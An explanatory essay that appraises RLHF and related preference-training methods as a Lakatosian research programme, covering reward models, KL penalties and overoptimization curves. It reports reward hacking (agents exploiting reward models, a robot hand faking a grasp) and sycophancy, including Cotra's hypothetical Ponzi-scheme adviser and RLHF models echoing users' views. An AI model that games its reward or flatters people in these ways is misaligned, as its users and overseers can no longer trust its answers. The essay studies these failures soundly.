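# Is preference optimization a progressive or a degenerating research programme?

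## What are RLHF, AI feedback and direct preference optimization?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. The oldest is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Two newer methods are AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the judgements using a much simpler procedure. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI among the developers that have used RLHF or a closely related method.

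All of these methods start from a language model that has been through pretraining, in which developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model can't yet answer questions the way an assistant would. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, explains that more quiz questions usually follow a quiz question in the training text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the text predictor into an assistant, and preference optimization is one part of it.

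### One prompt, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, uses an example throughout from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that it is good to check a recent source. The person judging preferred GPT-4's answer.

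Developers start with supervised fine-tuning so that the model can produce answers worth comparing. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, the model that set the standard recipe, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A contractor who got the South Africa question would write a good reply, and training would make similar replies more likely. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, which developers use to measure how much the model changes in later training.

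Imitation is limited because good answers are slow and expensive to write, as Liu and colleagues point out, and because qualities like tone or tact have no single correct version to copy. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Nobody can mark either poem correct, but most readers could pick a favourite far more quickly than they could write a better one.

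In the next stage, people choose between answers. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of those answers came from the project's own fine-tuned models, whereas the PRISM pair came from two unrelated models. Developers typically reduce such rankings to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, which record the preference but not the reasons for it. The Ramaphosa answer is more accurate than the Zuma answer, but it is also longer, more polite and more hedged, and nobody can tell from one comparison which of these qualities made it the preferred answer.

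### From choices to scores

A reward model turns the pairs into a single score for each answer, meant to stand for how much the judges would like it. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a number. To connect scores with choices, RLHF borrows a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

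Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.5 and the Zuma answer 1.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that judges will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Developers fit the reward model by working backwards from the judges' choices to the scores. They look for scores that make those choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected). With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the judge picked Zuma. In the second case, training would push the two scores strongly towards each other. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that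 no person has seen.

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Scores of 2.5 and 1.5 predict the same choices as 102.5 and 101.5, so a high score means that judges would probably choose an answer over lower-scoring ones, not that the answer is good. The formula also works only if all of a judge's reasons fit on one scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert says in his lecture that preferences change over time, depend on framing and are sometimes circular, but that RLHF reduces them to one number anyway.

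### Training against the score

Once developers have a reward model, they no longer need a person to judge every answer. The language model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, none with human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

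The trouble is that the reward model is a stand-in, fitted to limited data, and it has errors. Push a language model hard enough towards high scores and it will drift into answers that score well because of those errors. The score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, which is what researchers mean by overoptimization. The standard objective therefore charges the model for leaving its starting point:

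maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, π is the model in training, y is an answer from π, π_ref is the reference model, and E is an average over prompts and answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. It is zero when they agree and grows as π gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

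To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the reference model gives only the two South Africa answers, each half the time. Suppose also that the Ramaphosa answer scores one point higher than the Zuma answer, and that β is 1.

| How often the model answers "Ramaphosa" | Gain in average score | KL penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
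| 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.19 |

At best, the model names the right president 73% of the time, because the penalty that keeps it near its starting point also preserves some of its initial mistakes. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the optimum above 99.9%, which is good if the reward model is right about this question and bad if it isn't. Choosing β in effect means deciding how much to trust the reward model, but the penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

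The recipe worked well. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in any broader sense.

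### What AI feedback and DPO change

In AI feedback, a language model rather than a person picks the better of the two answers, often guided by written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

DPO trains the model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single loss function that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline, so developers need neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The loss still incorporates the Bradley–Terry formula and the KL penalty.

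AI feedback changes the source of the comparisons and DPO changes the training step, so a developer can combine them by running DPO on comparisons made by a language model.

### The line of descent

Lambert traces most of the history below, and he took part in some of it.

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train agents to play Atari games from human choices between clips of play. Earlier work had people score an agent's actions directly.
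- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues apply the idea to language models, with a reward model and a KL penalty already in place.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues use it to train models to summarize text.
- 2022: OpenAI builds InstructGPT, then ChatGPT with nearly the same methods. Anthropic uses RLHF on early versions of Claude and develops Constitutional AI.
- 2023: The DPO paper appears in May. It makes little mark until late in the year, when the teams behind the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 (Lambert worked on both) get it to work well with smaller training steps.
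- 2024: Researchers publish a long run of DPO variants. In the autumn, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 follows a preference stage of about a million pairs with a small round of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.
- 2025: The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases R1, which gets most of its reinforcement learning from checkable reasoning problems. Reward models for general preferences come in only at the last stage, to polish the result.
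- 2026: Several developers train separate specialist models and then distil them into one, meaning that they train a final model to match the specialists' outputs.

### Where preference training stands in 2026

In early 2023 most people thought of post-training as little more than RLHF, which is now one stage among several. In Lambert's account, supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, preference training shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds skills such as mathematics and coding. He places most of the new work in post-training in the last category. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the RLHF objective with a mechanical check in place of the reward model.

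Where such checks exist, some developers don't use a learned judge. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the reinforcement learning data came with a programmatic test of correctness, so the developers had no reason to train a reward model and accept its noise. Other teams have kept a preference stage. The developers of *Bathys* (2026), a search agent, run one before the main reinforcement learning. They compared DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and continued training from the KTO model. KTO is a borderline preference method, since its training data need not contain pairs. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe uses the older method, reinforcement learning against a reward model, instead of DPO because the reward model scores the answers the model currently gives rather than a fixed set of old ones.

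Preference training has come to rely less on human labels. The Rufus-Air team call their stage RLHF, but they collected no new human labels for it and took every score from an existing open reward model. DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that no program can check, it dropped the conventional reward model and trained the language model both to answer and to grade answers against written rubrics at the same time, using only a small set of human annotations. This seems related to AI feedback, although a rubric can grade a single answer without comparing it to another. Human judges still have a role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks, though this doesn't show that their choices enter training the way those of InstructGPT's labellers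 did.

DeepSeek's engineers have also come to doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much at present. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) deliberately introduced no new post-training algorithm and credited essentially all of its gains to better data and better practice environments. This is one company's assessment of its own recipe, which was built largely around checkable tasks, so it is weak evidence about preference training in particular. But it does make it harder to treat a better model as proof of a better method.

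Preference optimization works well enough that developers still use it nine years after the Atari experiments. But a method can stay in use for a long time while the research around it does little except repair earlier faults. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a line of research "progressive" or "degenerating" according to how it develops, but he had scientific theories in mind rather than methods for training software. Applying his terms to preference optimization therefore requires saying what would count as an advance.

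## What would make such a programme progressive or degenerating?

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted to tell good science from bad. He started from Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and that scientists should reject the theory when such an observation comes in. But good scientists often keep the theory anyway. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's laws couldn't fully explain how Mercury's orbit shifts around the Sun, and they kept those laws until Einstein offered something better. Lakatos thought they were right to do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016).

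Lakatos thought every theory faces known counterexamples from the day it appears. If he was right, even a long list of RLHF's failures can't settle whether the research is going well. That depends on how researchers respond to the failures, which becomes visible only over a series of theories. He therefore judged whole series, which he called research programmes.

### The core and the belt

The theories in a programme share a hard core of assumptions. In Newton's programme, Lakatos's favourite example, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. An astronomer can't work out where to look for Mars tonight from these laws alone. The astronomer also has to assume how many planets there are, how heavy they are, where they were last week and how the atmosphere bends their light. Lakatos called such auxiliary assumptions the protective belt. A failed prediction shows that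 at least one assumption in the core or the belt is false, but not which one. Members of a programme have a standing rule to keep the core and revise the belt instead (the negative heuristic). They also have a rough set of ideas about what to change or build next (the positive heuristic).

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, made up a story to show how far a scientist can go to protect a theory from contrary evidence. When a planet strays slightly from its calculated path, a Newtonian keeps Newton's laws and suggests that a small, unknown planet is pulling on it. He works out where the unknown planet must be and asks for a bigger telescope to find it. If the telescope finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing either, he blames the theory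 behind its instruments.

Lakatos counted this as good science, though it may look like a refusal to admit defeat, because each excuse gives astronomers something new to look for. He asked that every new version of a theory add testable content, and that tests confirm some of it at least "intermittently".

A strong positive heuristic lets researchers plan their work instead of waiting for observations that don't fit. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, circling a fixed Sun. This contradicted his own third law, since the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then moved on to several planets, to solid balls instead of points, and to spinning balls and the pull of planets on one another. He made few of these changes to explain an awkward observation. He already knew that his early models were false and roughly what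 would replace them.

### What counts as a new fact

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, defines both terms for a series of theories in which each one keeps whatever its predecessor got right. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some fact that nobody expected. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions also turn out to be true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Logic can show at once whether a theory makes a new prediction, but confirming the prediction may take indefinitely long.

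A new fact counts in a programme's favour only if it is surprising. If a biologist already knows that one swan is white, the theory that all swans are white predicts only more white swans, and Lakatos gave no credit for those. Preference optimization has many results of this kind. When RLHF improves a fiftieth model in much the same way as it improved the first few, the result is useful to the people building the model but adds very little evidence that the programme is progressive.

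Halley's comet was Lakatos's standard example of a surprising fact. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that most people in Newton's day took comets for warnings from God, while a little-known theory of Kepler's held that they moved in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets travel in ellipses and come back. According to Lakatos, Edmond Halley used it to calculate, from a short stretch of one comet's path, that the comet would return in 72 years. It did return, after both men had died, and neither of the other views had given anyone a reason to expect it. Lakatos got some details wrong, since the comet's period is about 76 years and Halley did not calculate its return "to the minute", as Lakatos claimed.

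His contrasting case was Marxism. Marxists predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with each other. When these predictions failed, they explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism, and also explained the revolution in industrially backward Russia, the 1956 Budapest uprising and the Russian-Chinese conflict after the event. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Marxism was at first theoretically progressive because its predictions were bold, but empirically degenerating because they failed, and Marxists later stopped making new ones.

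Lakatos had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary and later wanted a criterion that would count Soviet Marxism as degenerating, so he wasn't a neutral judge of this case. But the contrast is useful even to someone who doubts his history. Both programmes had failures, and both had members who explained them away. The Newtonians' explanations led to discoveries, while the Marxists', on his account, only accommodated events that had already happened.

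Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit, and physicists generally count this in its favour. But astronomers had known about the orbit for decades, so by Lakatos's first definition it wasn't a novel fact and the theory got no credit for explaining it. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as novel if no rival programme predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Einstein had designed his theory to solve other problems, so Mercury's orbit could now count as novel.

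Zahar's amendment matters a great deal for machine learning because researchers usually publish a method and its results together. Hardly any of the results are still unknown when outsiders first hear of the method, so it would be difficult to find a novel fact in the field by the original definition. Under the amended definition, whether a result is novel depends on whether the researchers built the method to get it.

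A change that earns no such credit may be ad hoc, or made up for the occasion. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, draw four conditions for a healthy change out of Lakatos's work. It should fit the programme's heuristic, keep the successes of the previous theory, predict something novel, and have some of its novel predictions confirmed. Lakatos called a change ad hoc if it went wrong in any of these ways:

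- It removes a known failure and implies nothing further that anyone could test. A physicist who declares that all bodies obey Newton except for seventeen odd ones has done this. In what follows, "patch" means a change of this kind.
- It implies something new, but tests don't confirm it.
- It may work, but nothing in the programme's own ideas suggested it.

String theory, which treats the basic objects of physics as tiny strings rather than points, may be an example of the last kind. In *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, Johansson and Matsubara (2009) describe how string theorists hoped to derive the constants of nature from first principles but got a vast number of possible values. Some then proposed that a great many universes exist, each with its own constants. Johansson and Matsubara point out that nothing in the theory's hard core had indicated many universes,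 and they count the move as a sign of degeneration.

### Problems of a programme's own making

All of this assumes that the programme makes predictions about the world. Lakatos also appraised one that didn't, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build an inductive logic. Carnap wanted rules for calculating how far evidence supports a scientific theory. This was a project in philosophy and mathematics, so nobody could fault it for failing to predict events.

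The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Lakatos's 1968 complaint about Carnap's research programme. To solve his original problem, Carnap had to solve several smaller ones, some of which led to further problems, and those to still more. He and his followers solved quite a few of them, so the programme looked busy and successful to its members. But work that began with the question of how facts support theories like Newton's ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

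Lakatos thought a change of problem could be good, as when researchers fail at what they set out to do but solve something more important. He called the change degenerating when the new problems are less interesting than the original one. In the extreme case, researchers work on "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

This version of the test suits methods at least as well as theories, because it depends only on what the work is for. By this test, preference optimization might be degenerating. Reward models have errors, so developers added the KL penalty, and then they had to choose its coefficient, β. Each step is a sensible response to the one before it but takes the work a little further from the question of what people want from an assistant.

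However, a chain like this doesn't prove much by itself. Newton's work had one too. His third law created the problem of the moving Sun, and solving it brought his model closer to the real solar system. A problem that a programme creates for itself counts against it if solving the problem only gets researchers back to where they would have been without it.

### How far to trust a verdict

Judging a programme means comparing it with its rivals. Lakatos held that scientists have no reason to regard a theory as falsified until they have a better one, which must explain the old theory's successes and add some of its own. Johansson and Matsubara concluded that string theory was degenerating by Lakatos's standard, but they couldn't recommend that physicists abandon it because they saw no progressive rival.

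Such verdicts are also clearer in hindsight, and later work can reverse them. Lakatos gave the example of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades inventing better ways to purify them. One of them, Jean Stas, gave up in 1860 and declared the idea baseless. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school realized that chemically identical atoms can differ in weight, which makes chlorine's 35.5 the average of a mixture. For much of the nineteenth century, a fair-minded chemist could have wrongly called Prout's programme a failure.

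The test also produced an embarrassing verdict within Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, compared two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in average IQ scores. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating relative to the hereditarian one. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of massive rises in scores from one generation to the next, which genetic differences can't explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as an "own goal" for the method. Lakatos had always allowed that a degenerating programme could recover, so the Flynn effect doesn't contradict his theory, but it does show that a confident verdict may be worth little while the evidence is still coming in.

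The philosopher Paul Feyerabend saw a deeper problem in Lakatos's failure to set a time limit. If a degenerating programme may always recover, its supporters can always ask, "why not wait a bit longer?" (Feyerabend, quoted in Branahl, 2024, *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*). Feyerabend argued that if the test requires scientists and funders to drop degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if it requires nothing of anyone, it is hard to distinguish from having no rules.

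Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. In his 1973 talk he allowed that scientists can honestly stay with a degenerating programme in the hope of reviving it, as long as they keep its record public. This answers at most half of the dilemma, and his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain no worked-out argument. Still, the reply is good enough for judging a record up to a given date. It also means that a verdict of "degenerating" wouldn't be a reason for developers to stop using RLHF, since a method can be the best tool available even when research on it isn't progressing.

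Lakatos thought that young programmes might need decades to produce results, and the Atari experiments are only nine years old. But Branahl argues that each discipline has its own rough sense of when results are overdue. Researchers can test many ideas about preference training in days or weeks, so they have had time to run a great many tests in those nine years.

Branahl also proposes a third verdict. He calls a programme stagnant if outside limits keep anyone from testing it, so that nobody can say whether it is progressing or degenerating. His examples come from fundamental physics. (Lakatos once used "stagnating" himself, but as another word for degenerating.) A stagnant programme has to meet four conditions:

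- Its members have gone so long without empirical progress that they see this as a problem.
- No promising rival exists.
- The obstacle is something the researchers can't control, such as the cost of the equipment or the limits of human intelligence, rather than a bad theory or bad methods.
- The subject is important enough that people go on working on it.

Preference optimization clearly meets only the last of these. Experiments are plentiful, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is at least a candidate rival. A long run of patches would therefore be hard to excuse as stagnation. Claims about answers that no available human or machine judge can check may be an exception, because nobody can yet run the decisive test.

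### Applying the test to a training method

Nobody seems to have published an appraisal of RLHF in Lakatos's terms. What follows is a reconstruction that the researchers who developed these methods never endorsed. Some philosophers and engineers would also object to any such appraisal, arguing that engineering has different aims from science. That objection needs a separate answer.

The most obvious difficulty is that a training method is a procedure, so it can't be true or false. But developers' reasons for expecting a method to work are claims about the world, and those claims can be tested. Using a reward model, for instance, assumes that scores fitted to some people's choices will carry over to answers that nobody has judged. That could be false, and experiments can show where it is.

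Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers just for being long. One developer subtracts a penalty for length. The answers get shorter, but the fix leads to no new predictions, so it is a patch. Another developer suggests that judges rely on length when they can't check the content. If so, their preference for long answers should weaken when they have more time or a reliable source to consult, and it should be strongest on subjects they know least about. Neither prediction was needed to shorten the answers, and experiments could refute both. Even if both developers end up writing the same code, only the second developer's explanation gives the programme a chance to progress.

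The other difficulty is deciding what the hard core is, and a verdict can depend on it. Research on MOND, a theory that changes the law of gravity so that physicists can do without dark matter, is an example. David Merritt applied Lakatos's test in 2020 and found this research progressive. Duerr and Wolf applied the same test and found that it wasn't, partly because they doubt that the various MOND theories share a hard core.

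Two hard cores seem defensible for preference optimization. The narrow one is that developers can learn what people want from comparisons between answers, represent it as a single score, and improve a model by raising that score while keeping the model near a reference model. Everything else belongs to the protective belt, including who judges the answers, which formula connects choices to scores, which algorithm trains the model, and how large β is. When a model behaves badly, a researcher who accepts this core blames the labellers or the reward model's training data and keeps the comparisons and the single score.

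The broad core is the claim that developers can teach a model the behaviour they want by evaluating what it does. The evaluation might be a comparison, a grade or a mechanical check.

| Method | Narrow core | Broad core |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Inside | Inside |
| AI feedback on pairs of answers | Inside, with a different judge | Inside |
| DPO | Inside, with the score implicit in the language model | Inside |
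| KTO (no pairs needed) | Borderline | Inside |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | A rival | Inside |
| Supervised fine-tuning on written answers | Outside | Outside |

The row for verifiable rewards makes the most difference to the verdict. The success of models like DeepSeek's R1 counts as the programme's own under the broad core, but as a rival's under the narrow core, where it may leave preference optimization looking worse. Someone could get a flattering verdict by choosing the broad core after seeing the results, so it's better to define both cores in advance and judge the programme by each.

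The narrow core may overstate developers' loyalty, since many of them switch methods whenever something else works better. The broad core commits them to too little. Duerr and Wolf complain that the principles common to MOND theories are too general to guide anyone's research, and "evaluate what the model does" is not much more specific. Evidence that imitation alone teaches the same behaviour at least as well would count against the broad core, but it's hard to think of much else that would.

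With either core, the appraisal comes down to four questions about each method:

1. What did its developers design it to fix? By Zahar's amendment, fixing that problem doesn't count as a novel fact, however welcome the fix is.
2. What else did the reasoning behind it imply? If the answer is "nothing", the method is a patch.
3. Did tests bear those implications out? One or two striking successes can outweigh many routine ones.
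4. Are its present problems inherited, new or self-made?

The last question comes from the Carnap case. Disagreement among judges is an inherited problem, because people disagreed about what makes a good answer long before anyone trained a reward model on their choices. A new problem appears when a method lets researchers attempt something they couldn't before. A self-made problem, such as a reward model's errors, exists only because of an earlier solution within the same programme. Most working methods have some problems of each kind, so what matters is where researchers spend their effort. If they spend most of it on self-made problems, the method needs good answers to the two questions about its further implications to count as progressive.

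## What did RLHF predict, and did it foresee its own failures?

RLHF depends on people being able to judge behaviour that they can't produce themselves. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers used such comparisons to train models for harder and harder tasks.

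### From backflips to assistants

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent learned from the reward model. With 700 choices per task, the agents did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as agents that could see the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices per game, agents improved at most of them, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. To train an agent to do a backflip, the researchers made 900 choices themselves in under an hour.

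None of these successes is a novel fact under Zahar's amendment, because the researchers built the method to produce them. Learning from comparisons wasn't new either. Others had tried it on much simpler tasks, and Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as scaling it up.

One result did surprise the researchers. In some runs they replaced the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 of its choices did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the reward model had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes learning easier. That may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

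The same project also produced two kinds of failure that researchers are still dealing with. In Pong, when the researchers collected all the choices at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of what the judges wanted. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to long rallies. In another experiment, later cited in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Here the judges misread what they saw, so a more accurate reward model would only have copied their mistake more faithfully.

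Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then applied RLHF to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate human summaries. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the gain, but correcting for length lowered their preference scores by only about 5%.

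Stiennon and colleagues then tried the Reddit models on news articles. Without further training, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and far better than the models that had imitated Reddit summaries. Improving Reddit summaries didn't require this result, and the imitation approach gave less reason to expect it. It is probably the best candidate for a novel fact in the early record. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, though, because the preference data took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and they couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality written summaries for the imitation models. Better examples might have closed some of the gap.

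InstructGPT extended the method to almost any written request. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This supports the assumption that scores fitted to some people's choices also reflect other people's preferences. On tasks that required answers based only on a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

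The models also followed instructions about computer code and sometimes in languages other than English, although the fine-tuning data contained very little of either. Ouyang and colleagues found this exciting and reported it as a discovery, not a forecast. It is less surprising given the earlier work they review, in which several teams had shown that fine-tuning on many written tasks, without any preference data, improves performance on new ones.

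RLHF also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. This patched a problem that RLHF itself had created. Researchers in the early programme were very good at getting the results they wanted, but they seldom predicted what else should happen.

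### A curve for overoptimization

That changed somewhat when Gao and colleagues studied the kind of failure seen in Pong. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that if they optimized a summarizer hard enough against its reward model, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences, but they couldn't predict when this would happen. Measuring it properly would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

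They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, and these curves fitted the results well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimization has moved the answers. The number a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling works out like this:

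| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, picking from 22,000 answers is no better than picking from six. The best-of-n curve always peaks at d = a/(2b), so a developer who has measured the early part of the curve can calculate where to stop.

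Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula still fit. They called this "a true advance prediction", and it is one of the few in the early literature. They also found that b changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which let them forecast the peak for other sizes.

Still, the forecast came from a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, and nothing in the hard core implied them. Another of their results was awkward for the programme, because in their setup a KL penalty gave no better gold score than stopping training earlier. They warned that this could depend on their settings, but it raises some doubt about whether the standard remedy for overoptimization did much beyond slowing training down. The same kind of curve fits DPO and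 related methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

An explanation for part of the curve came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve of quality. Training then amounts to choosing a good draw with the help of noisy comparisons. Leaving out a constant for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, they proved that the improvement can't exceed roughly

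s · √(2 · min(K, log M))

where s is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. When K is the smaller term, quality rises with the square root of the divergence, as Gao and colleagues had observed. When log M is smaller, moving further from the starting model can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick a better answer.

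The part about M was new, since Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad and colleagues derived one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This is close to what Lakatos asked for, since a few assumptions yield both an old result and a new one that holds up in a test. However, the judge was again a model rather than a person, and the formula levels off where the measured curves turn down, so it accounts for the rise better than for the fall.

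The formula also bears on a common defence of RLHF, that it is progress because its rewards withstand more optimization than earlier ones before behaviour goes wrong. Stiennon and colleagues have good evidence that they do. Optimizing for ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person, stopped helping much sooner than optimizing for their reward models, and at a much lower quality.

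Sceptics object that ROUGE is a weak baseline and that rewarding whatever a human approves of is one of the oldest ideas in reinforcement learning, since animal trainers have always done it. They are right about the idea, but the measured improvement is still real. However, developers built reward models to produce that improvement, so it makes RLHF a better tool without supplying a novel fact. Further gains may also require far more data. If the bound in Aouad and colleagues' formula is tight, a developer limited by data who wants to double the improvement has to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Developers can partly avoid this by collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes, as Christiano and colleagues did.

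These experiments also can't be used to study failures like the robot hand's, where the judges were wrong, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work.

### Who expected sycophancy?

Sycophancy is the best-studied failure in which the judges may be at fault. Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published in September 2021, a few months before InstructGPT, asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how good they look, and so may well choose a "Sycophant", who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra argued that training a powerful model on human evaluations could go wrong in the same way, because evaluators will sometimes approve of bad behaviour that looks good.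 One of her examples was a financial adviser model that puts clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent.

Evidence of a milder form came soon after. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had users introduce themselves as holding certain views, for instance on politics or philosophy, and then ask multiple-choice questions. RLHF models tended to choose answers that matched those views.

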